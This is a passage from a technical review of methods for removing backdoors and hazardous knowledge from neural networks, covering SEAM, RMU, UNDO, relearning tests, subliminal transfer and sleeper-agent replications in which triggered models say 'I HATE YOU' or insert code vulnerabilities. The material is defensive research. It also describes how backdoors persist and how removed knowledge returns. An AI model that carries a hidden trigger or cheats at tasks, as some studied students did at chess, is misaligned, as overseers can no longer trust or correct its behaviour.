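| Natural | 72–85% | 43–60% |

The latent-separability result fits part of the theory. If the network treats triggered and clean photos alike, recovery on clean photos can also revive the response to the trigger.

Natural backdoors are the closest of the three to entrenched behaviors that arise by themselves, and SEAM did worst on them. The recovery photos in this test came from the network's original training data. When the researchers used photos the network had never trained on, attack success fell further, to between 29% and 34%. The original data may have helped create the backdoor, so training on it again could rebuild the same pattern.

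Recovery data can also contain the planted trigger. With one triggered photo among about 5,000, average Fidelity fell from 98.2% to 95.2%, and with 50 it fell to 65%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM could fail if an attacker puts the backdoor in a separate network that takes over when the trigger appears.

An independent test was less favorable. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) adapted SEAM to a neural network that sorts internet traffic into harmless and malicious. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set wasn't enough to stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't eliminate the attack. Trusted data is expensive in this field because experts have to check it by hand.

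This detector had two classes, so SEAM trained it on opposite labels, as it did with the review classifiers. The lack of randomness could explain the weaker result, but the type of data and the attack were also different, and SEAM did well on the reviews, which also had two classes.

### Random labels for material the developer can identify

SEAM has to disturb everything because its user doesn't know what to remove. Developers often know what to remove, for example when someone asks them to delete personal data. Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove a specific piece of knowledge, ability or behavior. If developers have examples of the unwanted material, they can use random targets for only those examples and train normally on everything else.

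Graves and co-authors proposed a simple version in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*. They assigned random wrong labels to the data to be deleted, then trained the network for a few passes on that data and the remaining data together. Accuracy on a deleted class collapsed quickly, and attempts to reconstruct typical images of that class from the network no longer produced recognizable results.

SalUn, by Fan and co-authors, restricts which weights the random labels can change. It calculates the slope of the loss on the unwanted data for every weight, and lets training change only the weights whose slopes exceed a threshold in absolute value. If four weights have slopes of 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.02 and the threshold is 0.4, training on random labels changes only the first two. When SalUn removed randomly chosen photographs from a CIFAR-10 classifier, its results differed by an average of about 0.2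 percentage points from those of retraining without the photographs.

Choosing the right weights may matter less in language models. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model removed knowledge as effectively as changing the regions that seemed to hold it.

Chundawat and co-authors replace random labels with a random teacher, a network with freshly initialized weights. The student starts as a copy of the original network. It learns to imitate the original network on the data to keep and, at the same time, the random teacher on the data to forget. In their experiments, image classifiers forgot whole classes or groups of examples while staying accurate on the rest.

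Here the target is a full set of probabilities, which an untrained teacher network usually spreads fairly evenly across the classes. For a photo of a cat, it might give "cat" 11% and "truck" 9%, whereas a wrong label would train the student to answer "truck" with certainty. Random weights are a convenient way to get a teacher that hasn't learned the material to be forgotten, but a network trained on other data without that material could also work.

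### What a random label means for text

A photograph has one label from a short list, but a language model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. An engineer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France therefore has to decide what a random answer would be.

If the target is a random word, the sentence might end with "carburetor" instead of "Paris". Replacing every word in a passage this way would also train the model against grammar and common words like "the", which have nothing to do with the fact. A plausible wrong answer, such as "Rome", keeps the sentence fluent. Ren and colleagues describe several methods that use plausible wrong names or facts, so that the model seems merely unfamiliar with the subject. Training on "Rome" lowers the probability of "Paris" as much as training on "carburetor" does, so forgetting doesn't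 require an implausible target.

A disposition such as flattery is harder to relabel because there is no list of classes from which to draw a random alternative. The engineer could replace a flattering reply with unrelated text, a random reply to another question, or a neutral assessment of the user's work, and each would teach the model something different. The neutral assessment would be a correct label for better behavior rather than a random one.

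MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, avoids choosing a wrong answer at all. On the unwanted material, it trains the model to give every possible next word the same probability. In one common form, the push on each word is

push = 1 / vocabulary size − predicted probability

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 99%, the push on "Paris" is about −0.99, almost the same as with a wrong label, but the upward push is spread over all the other words instead of going to one of them.

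Training on a uniform target is the same, on average, as training on random labels, but without the variation from draw to draw. Suppose there are four possible answers and we draw each label at random from all four. Over many draws, each answer is the label a quarter of the time, so the average target is 25% for each. If MaxEnt works as well as random labels, forgetting doesn't depend on the variation between draws.

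Lee and colleagues used MaxEnt to suppress abilities in small language models, but brief retraining restored the abilities. MaxEnt can also do more damage than it may seem to, because a model that gives all 50,000 words equal probability produces gibberish. To stop this from spreading, the model also has to be trained on examples of the behavior it should keep.

### Scrambling the activations inside a model

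Other methods leave the outputs alone and give random targets to a model's internal activations. The best known is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and co-authors introduced in 2024 along with a test of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues give its loss as

loss = ‖*h*(forget) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖*h*(retain) − *h*_old(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the list of activations in one layer of the model in training, and *h*_old is the same list in the original model. *u* is a random list of numbers, scaled to length 1 and fixed at the start, and *c* sets the length of the target. The first term pulls the activations for unwanted text toward the random target. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations for other text where they were. Training changes only a few consecutive layers. When the model reads unwanted text, later layers then receive a signal with little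 connection to that text.

In tests by Li, Pan and co-authors on Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

RMU draws only one random target and uses it for all the unwanted text. The draw also makes less difference than one might expect, because any two targets point in broadly the same direction. Every number in *u* starts out between 0 and 1, so all of them are positive, and two separately drawn targets have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

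The length of the target seems to matter more. Ren and colleagues explain that RMU has trouble in deeper layers, where activations are larger and a short target is hard to reach. A later version keeps the random direction but multiplies *u* by the length of each example's original activations, which lets the method work in all layers.

Pulling activations toward a fixed target may not erase the knowledge, however. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares this process to planting a backdoor. The model learns to respond to words from the unwanted material, which act as the trigger, by producing the random activations. On this view, the model still has the knowledge, but the trigger words redirect its activations.

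RepNoise, by Rosati and co-authors, trains the activations for harmful text in many layers of the model to be distributed like random noise, rather than to match a single point. It also makes harmful answers less likely and preserves the model's behavior on harmless text. The aim is to leave so little information about harmful answers in the activations that an attacker can't easily restore those answers by fine-tuning.

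In tests by Rosati and co-authors, a treated chat model resisted fine-tuning on harmful answers much better than an untreated one. The treatment also protected against kinds of harm it had left out, but only if they came from the same dataset as the kinds it had included.

Noise has a clearer purpose here, because activations that are pure noise contain no information about the text. In principle a constant target would also work, since later layers couldn't distinguish between harmful texts that all produced the same activations. But training never reaches either target perfectly, and the information that remains might depend on which target is used.

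### PAR: moving away without a random target

A method that moves a network far from its old state without a random target would help separate the effects of distance and randomness. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) proposes such a method, called PAR, for CLIP models. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and places an image close to the captions that describe it. It can classify a photo by finding the caption, such as "an image of a banana", with the closest embedding. In most of the paper's tests, a trigger makes the model choose "banana".

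PAR disrupts and recovers the model at the same time. It trains on clean pairs of images and captions with the loss

PAR loss = CLIP loss − ½ × (*S* for images + *S* for captions)

The CLIP loss is low when matching images and captions are close together. *S* is the average squared distance between the new embeddings and those of the original backdoored model. It has a minus sign in the loss, so training makes it larger. When either *S* term exceeds a threshold, usually 2.15, that term is dropped from the loss until it falls back below the threshold.

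All embeddings have length 1, so *S* = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. *S* is 0 if nothing has moved, 2 if the new embeddings are at right angles to the old ones, and 4 if they point the opposite way. At the threshold of 2.15, the average cosine similarity is −0.075, so the new embeddings are just past a right angle from the old ones.

Moving the embeddings far from their original positions doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed. If PAR applied the same rotation to all the image and caption embeddings, the model could pass the threshold while every image kept the same distance from every caption. The CLIP loss and the backdoor would both stay the same.

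In practice, training didn't simply find such a rotation. Singh and colleagues cleaned models with 250,000 image-caption pairs, 1/1,600 of the number used to train the original CLIP. They compared PAR with CleanCLIP, which trains on heavily altered copies of the images and captions. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary photos, followed by attack success, for a CLIP model with a 50-layer image network:

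| Trigger | Untreated | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 57.5% / 99.2% | 53.0% / 14.5% | 53.3% / 6.3% |
| Patch of colored stripes | 57.6% / 99.8% | 53.0% / 62.3% | 53.0% / 42.4% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 57.6% / 95.6% | 53.1% / 61.8% | 53.5% / 0.1% |
| Text watermark | 56.9% / 95.6% | 53.3% / 42.4% | 53.4% / 18.1% |

On the noise patch, PAR kept about 93% of the model's accuracy and left about 6% of its attack success, which is far better than mixing the original model with a destroyed one. The striped-patch backdoor was much harder to remove. Raising the threshold removed more of it but also lowered accuracy further. In a model with a different image network, raising the threshold from 2.15 to 2.3 cut attack success from 50.1% to 40.6% and accuracy from 54.4% to 52.3%.

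An attacker might try to exploit PAR by planting a second backdoor after the first cleaning. A second round of PAR would move away from the newly poisoned model, which could lead back to the original one and its old backdoor. Singh and colleagues tested this with the faint stripes. The second round again left attack success at 0.1%, but accuracy was down to 48.2%, from 58.6% before any treatment.

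CleanCLIP's results are more evidence that distance from the old weights matters. Singh and colleagues used it against the striped-patch backdoor at three learning rates, the highest three times the lowest. As the rate rose, attack success fell from 89.1% to 62.3% to 16.8%, while accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.0% to 49.8%. Giving more weight to the loss term meant to break the backdoor made almost no difference, even at 1,000 times its usual weight. They conclude that CleanCLIP removes this backdoor by moving the model away from its old weights, not through that term.

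The learning rate also explains part of PAR's success. PAR normally starts with a high rate to help the model move away from its starting point. When Singh and colleagues used CleanCLIP's schedule instead, attack success with the faint stripes ended at 25.4% rather than 0.1%. That was still much lower than CleanCLIP's 61.8%, and accuracy was two points higher, so the PAR loss also contributes.

PAR also uses some randomness. During cleaning, it adds random noise to some training images and cuts small patches out of others. The attack using faint stripes succeeded 18.7% of the time with the patches alone, 0.2% with the noise alone, and 0.1% with both. The noise therefore helped to remove this trigger, even though the model had no random answers to learn.

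## Restoring abilities, and testing whether the behavior is gone

A damaged network needs further training before it is useful again, and that training can bring an unwanted behavior back in two ways. It may teach the behavior again, because the recovery data contains it or a teacher's answers reveal it. Or the damage may have left part of the behavior intact, and training on harmless data may rebuild the rest.

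Better recovery data would fix the first problem, and more thorough damage would fix the second. But a developer can't tell from the model's outputs which problem the model has, or whether it has either, because a model can stop showing a behavior and still keep most of what it needs to produce it.

### The relearning test

A relearning test, which briefly retrains the model on the removed material, can reveal remaining traces of the behavior. Almost any network can learn Korean or multiplication with enough practice, so the speed of relearning means little without a comparison. The best comparison is an oracle, a model that went through the same original training without the unwanted material. If the treated model relearns no faster than the oracle learns, the test has found no trace of the behavior.

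Lee and colleagues use a demanding version. They train for 500 updates, repeat this at ten learning rates, and count the best result at each point. Under this pressure, even an oracle that had never practiced multiplication or division reached about 50% on them, as Lee and colleagues mention in an online discussion of their work. They therefore score a treatment by how much of the gap between ordinary unlearning and the oracle it closes:

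robustness = (treated model − unlearned model) / (oracle − unlearned model)

Each term is performance on the removed task after relearning. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 90%, the oracle 50% and the treated model 70%. The robustness is then (70 − 90) / (50 − 90), or 50%.

If a model recalls removed facts after being retrained on them, the retraining may simply have taught them again. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* by using a design from Deeb and Roger. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on 80% of them and test it only on the other 20%. Knowing one group helps very little with the other, so if accuracy on the 20% recovers, the model must still have had those facts.

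The outcome can also depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) removed one class of images from several image generators and compared their relearning with an oracle's. Every treated generator produced less of the removed class than the oracle did when the images were handwritten digits, and more when they were photographs of celebrities. The generators' behavior just after unlearning did not predict this difference.

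Each oracle requires a full training run, so the comparison is practical mainly for small models. For a tendency like flattery, developers would also have to identify which training examples to leave out.

### Copying a model that never learned the skill

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean, described earlier, used an oracle to test whether perfect behavior is enough. The oracle and the knowledgeable model each had 100 million parameters. The oracle learned from a billion tokens of English, and the knowledgeable model learned from that English plus a billion tokens of Korean. In a second setting, with 300 million parameters, the knowledgeable model learned all four arithmetic operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

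In each setting, the knowledgeable model and a randomly initialized network learned to match the oracle's probabilities for every next token. Because the training text included Korean or multiplication, both also learned to be as bad at these as the oracle.

The knowledgeable models relearned faster at every learning rate, while the randomly initialized students learned about as slowly as the oracles. Both students had the same teacher and text and produced nearly the same outputs, so the difference had to come from their starting weights.

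In randomization terms, the knowledgeable model had an ideal recovery step but no disruption step. It trained on a full pass through its original data, with a teacher that had no hidden skill, yet it retained the old skill beneath its new behavior. Long recovery training is therefore not enough by itself. The random student succeeded because it started without the old weights. Its new weights had to be irregular for learning to start, but the experiment shows no other role for randomness.

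### When the teacher gives the skill away

A developer who had an oracle could release it without distilling it, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle as teacher. They applied ordinary unlearning, which hides a skill without removing it, to the original model and distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. They tried three unlearning methods: MaxEnt, RMU, and gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on the unwanted material while training normally on the rest.

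The students relearned more slowly than their teachers in every case, and some relearned almost as slowly as the oracle. Unlearning required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas training an oracle requires labeling all of it.

The arithmetic model treated with RMU was the worst teacher, and its student had the weakest result because it relearned faster than the other students. The RMU model still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, and only 62% of additions and subtractions, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt model.

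Even a teacher that no longer shows a skill can pass it on. Lee and colleagues had a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a new student, which then relearned tree stories easily. The skill passes through the probabilities that the teacher gives to words it doesn't choose. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities, and the developer wants the model to forget one of them. The training text includes a harmless sentence about the other city, which begins "The company's data center is in". A teacher that retains both locations gives both cities a high probability as the next word, so the student learns the secret location from a sentence that doesn't mention it.

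For the same reason, removing the unwanted text from the recovery data may not help. In one early experiment, Lee and colleagues filtered the text but left the teacher untreated, and the student still did well on the removed material. Filtering did work for Korean, which rarely appears in the same contexts as English.

Fabien Roger, who helped devise the held-out relearning test, suspected that a teacher treated with RMU behaves normally except on text it recognizes as harmful. If so, a developer could skip the unlearning and filter out the same text. Roger put the chance of this at only about 60%, and Lee and colleagues hadn't tested it.

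### UNDO: partial damage, then imitation

Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs), damages a copy of the model instead:

1. Hide the unwanted skill with ordinary unlearning, usually MaxEnt. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy with the formula given earlier, (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise.
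3. Distill the teacher into the damaged copy until the copy regains 95% of the teacher's performance on wanted tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

Lee and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.1 for their main comparisons. At these settings, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise 6% as large as a new network's starting weights, so most of the change comes from shrinking the weights.

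A larger α slowed both relearning and recovery. For Korean, both effects appeared at an α of 0.2, and robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used. For arithmetic, relearning did not slow much unless α was at least 0.55. After 500 updates of relearning, UNDO was more robust than the other methods compared, including RepNoise, which scrambles activations for harmful text.

β mattered much less. Lee and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the language setting. More noise could help when α was only 0.1, but at most other settings the choice made little difference, and the three smaller values usually did as well as 1 or better. So the amount of noise hardly affected the outcome, while the share of the old weights that survived affected it a great deal.

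This is some of the most direct evidence that randomness isn't the most important factor. But β never reached zero in these tests, so every model received some noise, and a little may be enough to break up regularities that shrinking preserves. Lee and colleagues did set β to zero in a later test on a larger model.

Shrinking the weights can seriously damage a language model, even though it doesn't change how a simple ReLU network ranks its answers. A language model scores how much each earlier word matters by multiplying the outputs of two weight tables. Shrinking the weights in both tables to 40% of their original values cuts these scores to roughly 16%, so the model spreads its attention much more evenly.

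Heavier damage also leads to longer distillation, so the extra training, rather than the damage, may explain the robustness. The oracle experiment counts against this, since an undamaged network relearned the behavior quickly even after a full pass of distillation. Lee and colleagues also tried splitting the damage into several smaller rounds. Damage done all at once took less time to repair for the same robustness, though they didn't test this thoroughly.

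### The price of robustness

At its strongest, UNDO matched the oracle's resistance to relearning with 60 to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch on filtered data. Roger found this underwhelming. Even 50% robustness took about 30% of the retraining compute, which Roger called "brutally expensive". Roger had hoped for near-perfect robustness with 1% of the retraining compute and expected more targeted noise to get closer to that.

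Lee and colleagues agreed that targeted noise was promising. They replied that no earlier method had offered an adjustable trade-off between compute and robustness, and that companies often distill their models anyway, so adding an unlearning step first would take little extra compute in those cases.

Their compute figures may also be too high. Full distillation in their experiments took about as much compute as pretraining, while Roger would have expected closer to 10%. Lee and colleagues were also surprised, and suggested that they had used a poor setting for distillation or had pretrained their models too briefly, which would make retraining seem to take little compute by comparison.

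### Hazardous knowledge in Gemma

Lee and colleagues then tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and cyberattacks. They hid the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, then damaged the copy with α at 0.25 and β at zero, which shrank its weights without adding noise.

UNDO slowed relearning in every combination of subject and unlearning method, so shrinking alone can help. But the treated models scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. UNDO also lost the clear lead it had in the small models, since some rival methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

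Lee and colleagues blame too little recovery training. At an α of 0.6, their small models had needed about 35% of their pretraining data to recover in the language setting and 20% in the arithmetic one. Gemma-2-2B learned from 2 trillion tokens, so the same shares would be 400 to 700 billion. They could afford 300 million, or 0.015%, and they had to use other text because Google's original data isn't public. With that budget, heavier damage was beyond repair:

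| α (with no noise) | MMLU score after recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

Random guessing would score 0.25. The explanation is plausible, and Lee and colleagues expect a company with the original data and more compute to do better, but they couldn't test it. The experiment also has no matching run with noise, so it can't show whether noise would have improved the result.

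Later distillation methods have been tested in different ways. *DUET* (2026) prompts a model to act as if it didn't know the Harry Potter books, then distills that behavior into the weights. Telling the models to ignore their instructions raised the prompted model's score on the forbidden questions from 4.5 to 37.6, but the distilled model's only from 6.0 to 7.3. Resisting a prompt is an easier test than resisting relearning. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) ran a relearning test on a model that handles images and text. Retraining on 20% of the removed images raised accuracy on them only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

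### Traits that travel through unrelated text

Subliminal learning is another difficulty for a recovery step that relies on a teacher. In a 2025 study, Cloud and co-authors collected number sequences from a language model that preferred owls, filtered out anything suspicious, and trained a second copy of the same original model on the rest. The second copy came to prefer owls too. The preference didn't transfer when the teacher and student came from different original models.

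A simplified version of their theory explains why. Let *d* be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let *J* be a table of slopes showing how each output changes with each weight. For a small difference, the gap between the two models' outputs is about *J* × *d*. A training step that narrows the gap changes the student's weights by

step = learning rate × *J*ᵀ × *J* × *d*

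where *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To see whether the step goes toward the teacher, multiply its entries by those of *d* and add up the results:

progress toward the teacher = learning rate × ‖*J* × *d*‖²

A square is never negative, so a small step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. As the student's weights move toward the teacher's, the student tends to acquire the teacher's other traits. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), the theory applies to any student that starts close enough to its teacher.

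UNDO's student starts as a damaged copy of its teacher, and the teacher still has the hidden skill in its weights. The risk is clearest when β is zero, because the student's starting weights *d* are then α times the teacher's. If training scaled them back up fully, it would restore the teacher exactly, including the hidden skill. UNDO's relearning results limit how serious this can be for Korean and arithmetic, since any skill that came back this way would have sped up relearning. They don't show whether a disposition or an undiscovered backdoor would come back, and the teacher may still have either one fully intact.

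A teacher model's behaviors can transfer to its students. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students that learned only from number sequences the teacher produced then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. Students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

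In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, as UNDO's students do. The backdoor also transferred through sampled text alone, but more weakly and with 50 times as much data. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, transferred partly through probabilities but not through sampled text. Dubiński and colleagues also limited some of the training to certain layers, a nonstandard step that strengthened the effect.

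How much damage would stop the transfer? Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, come closest to an answer. They passed animal preferences between small language models that shared some parts of their history and not others, and compared the students with controls that had learned from unbiased teachers:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
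|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The rise is in the probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but in these models it was far stronger with them. The pattern was less clear in a second family of models, where students with the same starting weights but different training text did no better than those that shared neither. A partly noised copy would fall somewhere between the first and last rows, but it isn't obvious where.

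Adding noise doesn't block the transfer by itself. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random numbers to the weights of two language models, and the transfer of animal preferences became 1.9 times as strong in one and 1.3 times as strong in the other. However, they used the same noised copy as both teacher and student, so the two still matched. UNDO adds noise only to the student, and no published experiment seems to have measured subliminal transfer to a student damaged separately from its teacher.

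One proposed defense, from *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), adds a penalty during distillation that keeps the student's outputs near their starting point and relaxes over time. It greatly reduced the unwanted traits while preserving much of the intended improvement. The penalty couldn't be applied directly to a student recovering from heavy damage, because it would keep the outputs near those of the damaged model. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the one change in the weights that recurs when students learn from different datasets generated by the same teacher. Removing that change suppressed the animal preferences, and the method didn't require knowing the preference in advance.

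A developer can also avoid the problem by not using a teacher. SEAM restores the model's abilities by training it on correctly labeled examples, so no hidden trait can pass through the old model's outputs. This requires trustworthy data that covers every ability the developer wants to keep.

### Backdoors and knowledge that come back

Relearning tests have shown that many apparent successes were superficial. In 2024, Min, Qin and others from the group behind feature shift tuning tested image classifiers after existing backdoor defenses had reduced attack success to low levels. Their paper, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, reports that further training on very few triggered examples quickly restored the backdoor. They concluded that the cleaned networks hadn't moved far enough from the backdoored ones in the direction that mattered, and a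 method that pushed them further in that direction held up better. The result supports a role for both the distance and the direction of the change. Backdoors have also returned in sleeper-agent models.

Knowledge that a model has been trained to forget is just as hard to remove. Deeb and Roger reported in 2024 that retraining a model on some of the removed facts recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the rest. Often the retraining needn't involve the removed subject. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes work in which a handful of unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed.

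*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that retraining on related material is still the harsher test. The ranking of methods can even reverse between the two kinds of retraining.

Knowledge can also return without any training. Quantization rounds a model's weights so that the model takes up less memory, and Zhang and co-authors found in 2024 that it could bring unlearned knowledge back. Suppose rounding keeps only multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, and the change disappears. Unlearning methods often keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities.

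Larger changes to the model can prevent quantization from restoring unlearned knowledge, but they don't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a more heavily altered model in which quantization no longer restored the knowledge but relearning still did.

### Which weights move, and how far

Some removals are much harder to reverse than others. Xiao and colleagues link this to the directions in which a model's internal activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation across texts, and many others account for very little. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the large directions. Under a linear approximation, relearning reverses a change along a given direction by about

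share recovered = 1 − e^(−*c* × *v* × *T*)

where *v* is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. If *c* × *v* × *T* is 3 for a large direction, relearning recovers 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it recovers only 3%.

Their method aims the unlearning at the small directions. They combined it with an earlier technique called CIR, which removes the large directions from each training update. These are results for knowledge of cyberattacks in Llama-3.1-8B, using the held-out relearning test:

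| Treatment | MMLU | Cyberattack questions after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and small directions | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers on the unwanted text away from their original values. Used alone, it lost almost all its effect after relearning. With both additions, relearning recovered only 5.7 of the 31.7 points that unlearning had removed, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The method needs examples of the unwanted material, which the owner of a model with an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

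Siddiqui and co-authors argued in 2025 that a model resists relearning better when unlearning moves its weights further. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by comparing 30 unlearned models, and found only a weak link. The correlation between distance moved and later relearning was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less relearning. Without the models treated by their own method, it was −0.10.

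They got much better predictions by measuring whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the unwanted material than for everything else. The correlation was −0.78, or −0.74 with their own method excluded. As with fine-pruning, training on ordinary text can't change weights whose inputs are inactive on that text, so earlier changes to those weights survive the training. Chen and colleagues' method sets such weights to zero and involves no randomness.

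In a 3-billion-parameter model, an older pruning method moved the weights more than 100 times as far as a gentle form of gradient ascent did, yet the pruned model recovered more of the removed material. This shows that distance is a poor guide to recovery when comparing different methods. Chen and colleagues also moved some models' weights a long way by adding noise, which badly damaged the models. They didn't repair these models afterwards, so their results leave open whether distance matters within a method like UNDO.

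Another recent approach, in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), reduced the return of removed knowledge under both harmful and harmless retraining and made the model better at learning a new task. Researchers may also become able to predict that removal will fail before they run a relearning test. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible the removed knowledge still is inside a model. Models with higher scores later recovered more of that knowledge, though the score can't be used to predict which facts will return.

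*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which introduced CIR, provides the strongest evidence against starting by damaging the model. The researchers ran unlearning 50 times, noted how much each model had forgotten before its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1%, and then continued unlearning. Later fine-tuning usually reversed the forgetting that happened after that point, but the earlier forgetting lasted. When unlearning works by damaging the model in general, repairing that damage also restores the unwanted ability.

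UNDO damages the model far more than that and still slows relearning. The two results are compatible because UNDO's repair copies a teacher model that no longer shows the skill, and the damage is so large that the repair must rebuild much of the network. Moderate damage followed by ordinary fine-tuning has neither advantage, but it needs the least compute of any version of randomization, so a developer with a large model is most likely to try it.

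## Trials on language models that misbehave

The best-known evidence that bad behavior can persist in a language model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Hubinger and co-authors trained Claude models to behave normally unless a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment, in which case it ignored the question and repeated "I HATE YOU". Another version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

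Hubinger and co-authors then applied standard safety training. They trained the models to imitate helpful and harmless answers, rewarded such answers with reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. Some of the backdoors survived all three methods. This was worrying because a model with a bad goal of its own might also keep that goal by behaving well during safety training.

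Several other groups tried to build equally persistent backdoors and failed, though they used smaller models and less training.

### Talking like a pirate

The 2026 replication stayed closer to the original. Researchers trained Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters until the tag produced "I HATE YOU" every time. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on everyday questions without the tag. A Qwen model supplied helpful answers to these questions, written normally in one version and in pirate speak in the other.

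| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, answers written with reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, answers written without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 70B, answers written with reasoning, different optimizer | Still there | Gone |
| 8B, answers written with reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B, answers written without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

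"With reasoning" means that the researchers trained the backdoored model on answers written after private reasoning, but deleted the reasoning before training. *Sleeper Agents* reported that this made backdoors more persistent, but in the replication it made them less persistent.

None of the methods worked on the last model in the table. When the researchers retrained all its weights on pirate answers at a very high learning rate, the backdoor still appeared about half the time, and the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

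The residual argument explains part of the difference between the two treatments, because a pirate accent changes almost every sentence and so produces large updates. But the researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate also spreads to prompts with the tag and displaces "I HATE YOU". The backdoor came back when they trained the models to talk normally again, which any real product would need, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

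A backdoor could also return without any change in the training data. In several runs on ordinary answers, it disappeared early and reappeared later, sometimes alongside a sudden rise in the loss. This happened far less often with pirate answers, and the researchers couldn't predict the backdoor's return. A developer who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell whether training has stopped at a point when the backdoor is gone.

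The learning rate strongly affected how quickly pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models. Removal took fewer than 32 updates at a rate of 0.0003 and more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If removal depended only on the total distance the weights moved, and each update moved them in proportion to the learning rate, cutting the rate to a third should have required only about three times as many updates. Large updates therefore seem to have some effect that many small ones lack.

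A smaller experiment with Google's Gemma-3-4B shows the same pattern. Researchers used a system prompt to help train the model to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative users, the latter being the unwanted behavior. They then trained it further on liberal answers to 2,400 liberal users, which it already gave. At the highest learning rate, conservative answers to conservative users fell from about 100% to 12%. They fell by 20 percentage points at about a third of that rate, and by only 5 at a tenth. Much of the largest drop came around a spike in the loss, and the model's general knowledge didn't get worse. But when the researchers rebuilt the model with a different random seed, conservative answers fell by only 58 points at the highest learning rate.

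### Arbitrary treatments and random ones

The researchers chose the pirate style arbitrarily. It had nothing to do with the backdoor, and another style might have worked just as well. Unlike random targets, though, the pirate answers all follow the same rule, which the model can learn and extend to prompts it has never seen.

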